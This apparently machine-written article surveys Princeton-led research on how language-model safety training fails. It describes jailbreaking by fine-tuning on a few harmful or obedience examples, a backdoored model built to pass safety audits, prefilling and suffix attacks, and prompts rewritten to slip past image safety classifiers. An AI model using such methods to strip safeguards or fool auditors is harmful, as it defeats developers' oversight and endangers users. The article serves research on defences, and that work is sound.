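# Prateek Mittal's students and collaborators in research on language model safety

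## Mittal, his students and his co-authors

Prateek Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University who works on the security and privacy of computer systems. Since 2023, he, his doctoral students and other co-authors have published a series of studies on how safety training can fail in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mittal and most of the students worked on older problems in computer security before turning to language models. Some of the students now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA.

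### From internet routing to machine learning

Mittal earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois under Nikita Borisov and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley with Dawn Song, according to the Blavatnik Awards, science prizes for which he was a finalist in 2025. He joined Princeton in 2013. In some of his early work, he showed how attackers could compromise Tor, a network that journalists, lawyers and others use to browse the web anonymously. Princeton Engineering's *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows* (2026) credits him with pushing other researchers to treat attacks on internet routing as a central threat.

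His best-known result concerns website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Before issuing one, an organisation called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by contacting the domain over the internet. Mittal, Henry Birge-Lee and their colleagues found that an attacker could defeat this check without breaking any encryption. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and they accept many of these announcements without verifying them. An attacker who announces a false route can therefore redirect the authority's query to their own machine, answer it, and receive a valid certificate for somebody else's site.

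The main remedy was to run the check from several points on the internet at once, since a false route seldom reaches all of them. The team also proposed that certificate authorities treat very recently changed routes with suspicion. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, commented on the ideas early in the project and then announced that it would adopt the multi-point check (Princeton University, 2018). By 2024 the method had supported the issue of over 2.5 billion certificates to 350 million websites, according to the Association for Computing Machinery, as cited in Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal wins ACM Grace Hopper Award* (2024). The method became an industry-wide standard the same year.

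Meanwhile, Mittal built up a group in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail. The field centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model respond wrongly. His student Chong Xiang worked on attacks in which the attacker controls one small patch of an image. Xiang and Mittal describe two defences in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*. PatchGuard limits how much of the image each of the model's internal features can depend on, so that a patch corrupts only a few features, and then combines the features so that a few corrupted ones cannot change the result. PatchCleanser instead masks out the attacker's pixels. Xiang calls such defences certifiably robust, meaning that the designer can prove, for a given image, that no patch within stated limits will change the model's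 answer.

Two other students, Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie, began by studying backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker has chosen. Many defences assumed that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the model's internal representations. In a paper with Mittal at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Qi and Xie designed poisoning attacks that suppress this separation. On his student homepage, Qi describes his later work on language models as an extension of this research.

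### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces an answer one token at a time. Before release, developers put the model through safety alignment, which is training that makes it refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's other rules. For example, an aligned model asked for instructions on stealing from a charity will answer with something like "Sorry, I can't help with that." A jailbreak is any method that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In Princeton Engineering's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Mittal points out that people with no coding knowledge can find jailbreak templates online.

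Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, often by a customer who wants it to do one job well. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the model on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or retrain it, and the developer cannot supervise what they do.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the techniques overlap. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The user may have no part in the attack and may well be its victim.

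### Advisers and co-authors

Mittal co-advised Qi with Peter Henderson, an assistant professor of computer science and international affairs at Princeton. Henderson is also a senior author on most of the language-model papers and deserves as much credit for that work as Mittal. Mittal and Mung Chiang advised Vikash Sehwag, an earlier student who worked on making image classifiers robust. Mittal also advised Xiang, and Xie and David Huang name him as their only adviser.

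Other recurring co-authors are not members of Mittal's group. Kaixuan Huang shared first authorship with Qi on a 2023 paper about jailbreaking models through images, and he co-wrote SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. His adviser is Mengdi Wang, also at Princeton. Luxi He, another SORRY-Bench author, works under Danqi Chen and Henderson. Ruoxi Jia and Yi Zeng, who worked on the 2023 fine-tuning study, were at Virginia Tech.

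Some connections are older. Qi and Xie both studied at Zhejiang University and co-wrote a 2022 paper on backdoors without Mittal. Qi and Xiang each did a research internship with Bo Li, a specialist in adversarial learning who later co-wrote papers with the Princeton group. Mittal has kept publishing with Song, his former postdoctoral adviser. Princeton University's list of 2025 papers includes two by Mittal, Song, Jia and others on measuring how much individual pieces of training data influence a model.

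The shallow alignment paper, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR in 2025, had funding from a Princeton engineering innovation grant and from the Foundational Research Grants of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. It also had a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI, part of a fund for outside research on controlling very capable AI. The computing came from one cluster at the Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative and another at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Qi held a Princeton fellowship, and Kaixuan Huang held one from Google.

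OpenAI, whose models these researchers tested, helped to pay for the research into a weakness in products like its own, and later hired the lead author. It has also given Mittal a faculty research award, which is missing from Princeton's June 2024 list of his honours but appears in Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal named ACM distinguished member* from February 2025. None of this casts doubt on the experiments.

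### Where the students went

Qi had joined OpenAI by 2025, when Princeton Engineering reported that he was working on AI safety there. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, describes his job on its page *OpenAI Safety Team* as making language models robust. It lists him as a mentor in the security of AI systems, alignment training and adversarial robustness. These subjects are close to those of his thesis years, but his work on them at OpenAI is hard to judge from outside because he does not appear to be named on any OpenAI safety paper.

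Xiang finished his doctorate in 2024 and in 2025 joined the Security and Privacy Research team at NVIDIA, where he works on algorithms that protect AI models and systems. David Huang is on leave from his doctorate and researches the safety and security of language models at Anthropic. Sehwag went to Sony AI, where he led work on the safety and usefulness of large generative models. Sources disagree on whether he is still at Sony or has moved to Google DeepMind. Kaixuan Huang had interned at DeepMind and was still a doctoral student in May 2025.

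Xie, who has also been an intern in Meta's generative AI group, was still publishing with Mittal in 2026. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the classifiers that check generated pictures for nudity and sexual content. The team kept the forbidden element and changed the harmless parts of the scene, for example by putting a nude person among clothed ones. On a set of 36,000 synthetic images, classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The team then used these failures to train a language model to rewrite prompts so that the images get past the classifiers. With the rewritten prompts, the chance of getting such an image out of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rose from zero to over 50%.

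### Accidents and adversaries: the 2024 position paper

In May 2024 most of these people co-wrote a paper giving their shared view of the field, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors, from 17 institutions, included Henderson, Xie, Kaixuan Huang, Sehwag, Jia, Wang, Song and, listed last, Mittal. The second author is Yangsibo Huang, also of Princeton. Xiang and David Huang were not co-authors. The authors thank a Princeton reading group on language model alignment for its support.

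The paper reports no experiments. It distinguishes safety from security and argues that things go wrong when officials write rules with only one of them in mind. The authors use "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and "security" to mean protecting the system from people who set out to exploit it, for instance by poisoning its training data. Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot giving false information that nobody asked it to invent. The authors concede that there is a grey area, because casual users sometimes feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and they can do real damage without being attackers in any serious sense.

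What makes the distinction useful is that accidents and attacks call for different arithmetic. Accidents follow a fairly stable pattern, so an engineer can estimate how often each kind occurs and work on the common ones. An attacker looks for the rare case and repeats it. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times may, as Qi and colleagues put it, occur every time for someone who controls the route to it. In machine learning the two attitudes correspond to two standard objectives. For safety, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average loss L as small as possible over the inputs x and correct answers y expected in use:

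min over θ of E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

For security, an adversary first picks the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ, and the developer minimises the loss that remains:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Companies follow the first formula for safety alignment. They collect examples of harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. This reduces harm from ordinary use, and the authors object to critics who dismiss it because jailbreaks exist. But someone attempting a jailbreak will use requests that are not among those examples.

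Qi and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer a common complaint about jailbreak research, that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is too poor to matter. They reply that the guardrail is a property of the system, and that an attack which breaks it is a security failure regardless of the harm it does now. Studying the guardrail separately prepares developers for models whose advice will be better. Security researchers often think this way, and the argument resembles Mittal's work on certificates. A domain check made from one place works almost every time, but its record in ordinary use is little guide to what happens when somebody reroutes the traffic. The reply justifies the research, but regulators cannot use it to judge how much a given jailbreak should worry anyone today.

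The paper takes its evidence that the confusion has consequences mainly from other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for medical devices but still had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and legislation followed in 2022. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. For language models, the paper reports that "safety" appears 299 times in Meta's technical report on Llama 2 and "security" five times. The word count is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under another name. The medical case is stronger, because regulators had to go back and add what the first framework had left out.

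They therefore recommend that anyone managing AI risk name both objectives explicitly and judge each protective measure twice, once against accidents and once against attackers. They want red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its faults, to state which kind of adversary they are imitating. They advise diplomats to define their terms before negotiating, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. They also advise lawmakers to expect less of watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-made. Watermarks help when nobody is trying to hide the origin, but a determined person can remove them.

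The two aims can also conflict. Training a model to withstand adversarial examples often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which can make it less safe for people who use it normally, and the authors offer no general rule for balancing the two. They also didn't settle the argument over definitions, in which some researchers treat security as part of safety and others do the reverse. A year later, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) was still setting out the boundary, and it made a similar call for a single framework covering both. Fine-tuning is hard to place on either side of the boundary because a customer can remove a model's safety alignment on purpose, or by accident while training the model for something harmless, as Qi, Mittal, Henderson and their co-authors found in 2023.

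## The 2023 fine-tuning study and its route to OpenAI and policymakers

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2 with a guide that recommended fine-tuning it for custom products. Both companies had worked hard on safety alignment but had designed it for people who type requests into a finished model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the alignment survives when customers can also retrain the model. They posted the paper on October 5, 2023, and the conference version appeared at ICLR in 2024. Qi, Yi Zeng and Xie were the lead authors. Mittal and Henderson, who was still at Stanford, shared the advising equally, and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research was another co-author.

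### How the authors measured harm

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, where a customer uploads examples and OpenAI does the training. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chat version of Llama 2, they followed Meta's official procedure. Each training example has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and the answer a that the customer wants. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ to the model's parameters θ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

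min over Δθ of Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning formula has no term for preserving the refusals the developer trained earlier, so nothing in the procedure counteracts customer examples that weaken them.

To build the test, the team sorted the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit into 11 categories, such as malware, fraud, physical harm and tailored financial advice, and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all. Some requests came from earlier collections of hostile prompts. Language models, including a copy of GPT-3.5 that the team had already jailbroken, drafted others. The team left out legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, which OpenAI's policy also restricted, because the aligned models mostly complied with such requests. A low score on the test therefore doesn't mean that a model follows the whole policy.

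GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers got a 5. The authors also compared GPT-4's grades with those of human raters. They share the test set, HEx-PHI, only with researchers they have approved, because some requests led jailbroken models to produce what looked like real links to malicious websites. For everyone else, they published results on a public set of less realistic prompts.

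### Three kinds of training data

In the first experiment, the authors acted as attackers and trained the models on plainly harmful requests and answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate on 330 test requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had generalised from a few bad answers to most kinds of prohibited request.

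In the second experiment, the researchers assumed that a company would screen its customers' training data, so they wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience to the user first. After enough training, these conversations weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety almost as much as the openly harmful examples had.

The third experiment involved no attacker. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. The harmfulness rate rose after training on each dataset.

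| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest rate) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

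The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't account for the rise.

The harmless datasets did less damage, but they may matter more in practice because customers who train a model on them have no reason to expect damage. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a company that builds a chatbot for high school students and assumes the original alignment will hold. They suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that learning to be more helpful may work against learning to refuse. The experiments did not distinguish between these two causes, and some of the same authors later traced much of the weakness to the first few tokens of a model's answer.

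Small differences between these figures probably mean little. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly large swings in safety scores. That could easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88.8% after ten harmful examples and 87.0% after fifty, but it is hard to see how it could explain a rise from 1.8%. The scores also don't show how dangerous the answers were. The 2023 study's authors say that judging whether harmful answers would be realistic and practical needs experts in each field, and they left that to later work.

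### Where the proposed fixes fell short

OpenAI already screened the data that customers uploaded, but as far as the authors could tell, their attacks triggered none of its checks. They also ran their 100 harmful examples through several public moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, given the authors' grading instructions, flagged all 100, so a much better screen was already possible in 2023. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the obedience examples, and a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing for a screen to flag.

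The researchers then tried mixing proper refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Adding 250 refusals to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%, which was no better.

A company could also test every model after fine-tuning and refuse to release those that fail. Qi and Xie had worked on backdoor attacks before, and the team built one to show how an attacker could pass such a test. Their model gave the worst kind of answer to 63.3% of test requests that included a secret trigger but only 4.2% of those without it, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have approved the model.

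### Parallel discoveries

Other groups reached the main result at nearly the same time. Slightly earlier in October 2023, Xianjun Yang and colleagues posted *Shadow Alignment*, on how easily someone can subvert an aligned model. Qi and colleagues list it among the works that came out after they had submitted their own paper. In November, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues posted *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, on a stronger OpenAI model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common alignment method.) In December, the research organisation FAR AI described a related fault in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*. After fine-tuning on ten questions and answers about people's email addresses, GPT-4 gave the correct address for at least 10 of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training data.

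Several groups therefore discovered at about the same time that a few harmful examples can undo safety alignment. The Princeton-led paper has a better claim to the finding about harmless data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for both findings and calls the harmless-data result surprising, though Chen co-wrote both papers. Qi and colleagues also ran the same test on a closed and an open model, and they took this comparison to policymakers.

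### From disclosure to the Stanford brief

The authors sent their results to OpenAI before publication. They wrote that OpenAI might use the results to make its fine-tuning service safer, and warned that new safeguards could stop other researchers from reproducing the attacks. They did not name any safeguard that OpenAI had added, so the disclosure shows that OpenAI knew about the problem early, but not that it changed anything in response. The authors seem to have had good relations with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had given them research credits for its service, and a Meta employee commented on the 11 risk categories.

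The press began covering the subject within days. Tech Newsday's *Fine-tuning can bypass AI safety guardrails, researchers* (2023) reported the ten examples and the $0.20 cost on October 13, and later that month the New York Times ran an article on how weak the guardrails of AI systems were. On November 2, Henderson wrote about the findings for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), arguing that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is closer in risk to an open one than people assumed.

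On January 8, 2024, HAI published the full version of the argument as a policy brief by all seven authors, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The brief begins with OpenAI's position on regulation, which was that a model like GPT-3.5 is not high-risk if its provider forbids dangerous uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Henderson and colleagues reply that the same companies sell a service that lets customers remove those guardrails. In their experiments, removing them was as cheap and easy with the closed model as with the open one. At the time, some policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on open models, partly for safety reasons. Henderson and colleagues thought such limits would miss much of the risk, because customers could fine-tune most closed models too.

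They wanted policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it. They said companies should warn customers that fine-tuning may remove safety alignment, and governments should encourage developers to share the tools for restoring it. They also asked for legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly, and for guidance on what those researchers should publish. They had found working links to malicious sites in other teams' papers.

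The best counter-argument is that a company running its own model can still act after someone has broken the guardrails. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) addressed this in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA accepts that users can get around a closed model's safeguards by jailbreaking it or by fine-tuning it through the company's service, but the company can see how people use the model and can cut them off. A developer that has published a model's parameters can do neither, and people who have downloaded them can pass copies on by other routes. NTIA says the protections available to closed models might turn out to add a good deal of safety.

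Henderson and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that closed models might prove easier to protect in future, though customers would lose some privacy because the company would have to inspect their data. The 2023 experiments support the concession, because GPT-4 caught every openly harmful example, and only a company that controls the training can require such a check. The brief was right about how easily both kinds of model lost their guardrails in 2023, but it overreached in extending the comparison to their whole "risk profile". The two sides ended up fairly close on policy, since NTIA also recommended that the government not restrict open models.

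NTIA's mention of fine-tuning shows that officials knew about the problem within a year. It is weak evidence that this team influenced them, because several groups had published the same result by then.

### OpenAI's tests of its own open model

Firmer evidence of changed practice comes from August 2025, when OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model. The five authors, all at OpenAI, therefore attacked the larger gpt-oss model before release. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was near zero, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology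 and hacking.

The older kind of test can miss a lot. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored higher than the human experts. On most other biology tests and all the hacking tests, the retrained model did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

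OpenAI in effect assumed that anyone who wanted to remove the refusals would succeed, and it based its case for release on what the model could do without them. One would draw the same conclusion from the 2023 study, but OpenAI's paper does not cite it. For the claim that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from an open model, the paper cites *Shadow Alignment* and several other works, including a later paper by Qi, Mittal, Henderson and others on attempts to make safeguards last. OpenAI therefore knew the group's work, but its paper does not indicate whether that work led it to run the tests. Qi now works at OpenAI but is neither an author of the paper nor among the people thanked in it.

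An outside reviewer's effect on the tests is easier to trace. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations on an early draft, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. For example, OpenAI reran one biology test after METR asked for further checks, and added training data that more closely resembled that test. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds at which it would have called the model dangerous, although METR asked for them twice. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval.

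### Newer models and Chen's follow-up work

Some later models than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the same weakness. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR AI reported that it could easily remove the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which were among the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. It reported the same of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. All four are older than the models these companies sell in late 2026.

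In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models from different developers. With the most efficient method, 13 harmful examples were enough to make three of them much less safe. The fourth, Google's Gemma 2, resisted ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, but not a method that also shows the model which answers to avoid. Attempts to restore the models' safety succeeded only partly and often made them somewhat less useful.

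Pin-Yu Chen has kept working on why this happens. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), he and his co-authors analyse the remedy of mixing safety examples into a customer's data. Whoever does the fine-tuning often lacks the developer's original safety data and has to use a substitute. The training then minimises

loss on the customer's task + λ × loss on the substitute safety data

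where λ is the weight given to safety. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much safety the model can lose. Part of the limit shrinks as λ grows. The rest depends on how far the substitute data differ from the original, and raising λ does nothing to reduce it. This fits the 2023 result in which 1,000 refusals worked no better than 250, though an upper limit can't prove that such a plateau must occur. They also show that safety training can interfere more with the customer's task when the two sets of data contain similar prompts but call for different answers.

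Their experiments on Llama 2 agreed with the theory, but used a general collection of instructions in place of safety data. The results are therefore better evidence about how a model loses earlier training in general than about how it stops refusing.

Chen's 2026 paper with Hsiung deals with refusals directly. The team trained several copies of Llama 2 on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data a customer would later use for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.7% of answers were harmful with similar safety examples and 39.7% with dissimilar ones. When the team also mixed refusals into the Alpaca data, the rates fell to 27.7% and 17.3%. Dissimilar examples had no advantage when the team fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, where the rates were 67.0% with similar examples and 69.7% with dissimilar ones. Choosing safety data this way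 gives some protection against accidents but, on these figures, almost none against an attacker.

Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep their safety data secret, because attackers could use it to choose the most damaging training examples. This advice is hard to reconcile with the 2024 brief, in which Chen and his co-authors urged companies to share their safety measures so that customers could restore them after fine-tuning. By Chen's theorem, customers do this best with data close to the developer's original safety data.

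## Why safety training breaks so easily

The 2023 study did not establish why so little training could undo a model's refusals. Some of the same researchers looked for the cause first in the model's parameters and then in the order in which it writes its answers.

### Where refusals sit in the parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2's chat models for the parameters that make them refuse. They presented the work, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and Yangsibo Huang developed the main ideas, Mengdi Wang and Henderson co-advised the work, and Mittal, Xie and Qi were also co-authors.

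A model needs general ability in order to refuse, because it has to understand a request before it can decline it. When the team deleted the parameters that mattered most for refusals, the model's average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is roughly what guessing would give. They therefore looked for parameters that matter for refusals and for little else. They scored every parameter twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. The score estimates how much the model's loss L would change if the parameter W were set to zero:

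score(W) = average of | W × ∂L/∂W |

They classed a parameter as safety-critical if it scored among the highest on refusals but did not also score high on ordinary instructions.

Deleting these parameters, less than 3% of the total, made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. Guessing scores nearly 0.4, so that accuracy is weak evidence that the model was otherwise undamaged. The team got a clearer result by splitting the model's weight matrices into 4,096 components, known as ranks, and deleting some that affected refusals but had little effect on ordinary answers. In one test, compliance rose from zero to 71% and accuracy stayed at 0.58. About 2.5% of the ranks were safety-critical. The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may have been useless rather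 than harmful.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few parameters that refusals seem to depend on would protect refusals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on examples from Alpaca, the harmless dataset from the 2023 study. After ten examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests when no parameters were frozen and 23% when two-thirds of its parameters were. After 100 examples, the figures were 94% and 89%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen parameters.

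### The first few tokens

The group's best-known explanation came from studying the model's answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Five of the eight authors, including Mittal and Henderson, were at Princeton, and three were at Google DeepMind. ICLR (2025) named the paper one of three Outstanding Papers from a shortlist of 36. Mittal also co-wrote one of the three honourable mentions, with Song and Jia.

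The researchers took the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 test and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave a request x and the first k − 1 tokens of its harmful answer y to two versions of the same model, one from before safety training (the base model) and one from after it (the aligned model). Each version assigns a probability π to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ at position k:

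KL(k) = Σ over v of π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

A divergence of zero means the aligned and base models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence is high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

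Changing only the first few words of a model's answers is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. The base version of Llama 2 gave the worst kind of answer to 68.6% of the harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Standard training methods do little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for a model don't write ones that begin to help and then refuse. When developers reward the model for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would do if it had begun to help.

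Several jailbreaks that look unrelated would then have the same cause. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer and lets the model continue. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 produced the worst kind of response on 42.1% of requests. Other attackers use a program to search for a string of characters they can add to a request to make the model likely to begin with "Sure, here is". Someone can also repeat a request with different randomness settings until an answer happens to start without a refusal.

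When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from 2023, the largest corrections were also on the first few tokens. Six updates raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had seen similar differences between early and late tokens, and that attackers were already exploiting them. Their contribution was an explanation that connects the attacks, though they say it does not cover every weakness in safety alignment.

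### Two remedies

The divergence curve alone can't prove that shallow alignment causes the jailbreaks. Experiments with the proposed remedies are better evidence, because they change the depth of the alignment and measure the effect on the attacks.

For the first remedy, the team trained Llama 2 on answers that start badly and recover. In a typical example, the answer gives the first step of some dangerous instructions and then breaks off into a refusal. With h for the harmful answer, r for the refusal and k for the number of harmful tokens that come first, the training minimises

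α × E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

The second term uses ordinary requests x′ and the model's original answers y′ to keep the model useful. The team set α to 0.2. They set k to zero in half the safety examples, which gives a plain refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest.

| Attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
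|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement against prefilling is the least surprising, since the training imitates that attack. The drop from 54.9% to 11.3% under varied randomness settings is more persuasive, because the training contained nothing like them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safety training. Meta had not published its safety training data, so the team had to add the recovery examples to a finished model. They expect that including the examples from the start would work better.

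The second remedy is for companies that sell fine-tuning. It replaces the usual training objective with one that restrains the early tokens:

min over θ of E[ −Σ over t of (2/β_t) × log σ( β_t × log [ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ] ) ]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β_t sets how tightly the objective holds token t to the aligned model's behaviour. In effect, the objective multiplies the ordinary training signal at each token by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the customer's preferred token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.89 if β_t = 0.1, but about 0.02 if β_t = 2, so learning at that position has almost stopped. The team set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

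| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary objective | Llama 2, restrained | Gemma, ordinary objective | Gemma, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

These results are much better than those the team got in 2023 by mixing refusals into the customer's data. But Qi and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the defences may find ways around them.

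Henderson told Princeton Engineering that developers face "a careful balancing act", because tighter constraints on a model's answers remove some of the flexibility that makes it useful. In the paper's tests, the loss was small. The restrained objective lowered Llama 2's score on maths word problems from 41.7% to 37.4% and changed the other fine-tuning results by less than two points. These tests covered only two small models and may have missed effects that a company's customers would notice. Mittal said deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

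### Safeguards for open-weight models

The restrained objective works only if the company runs the training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose a different objective, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of these safeguards. Its co-authors from Google include the security researcher Nicholas Carlini.

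Both methods scramble the model's internal representations of harmful material. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that TAR withstood up to 5,000 training steps. TAR's developers had discussed their work with Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson, and thanked them in the paper.

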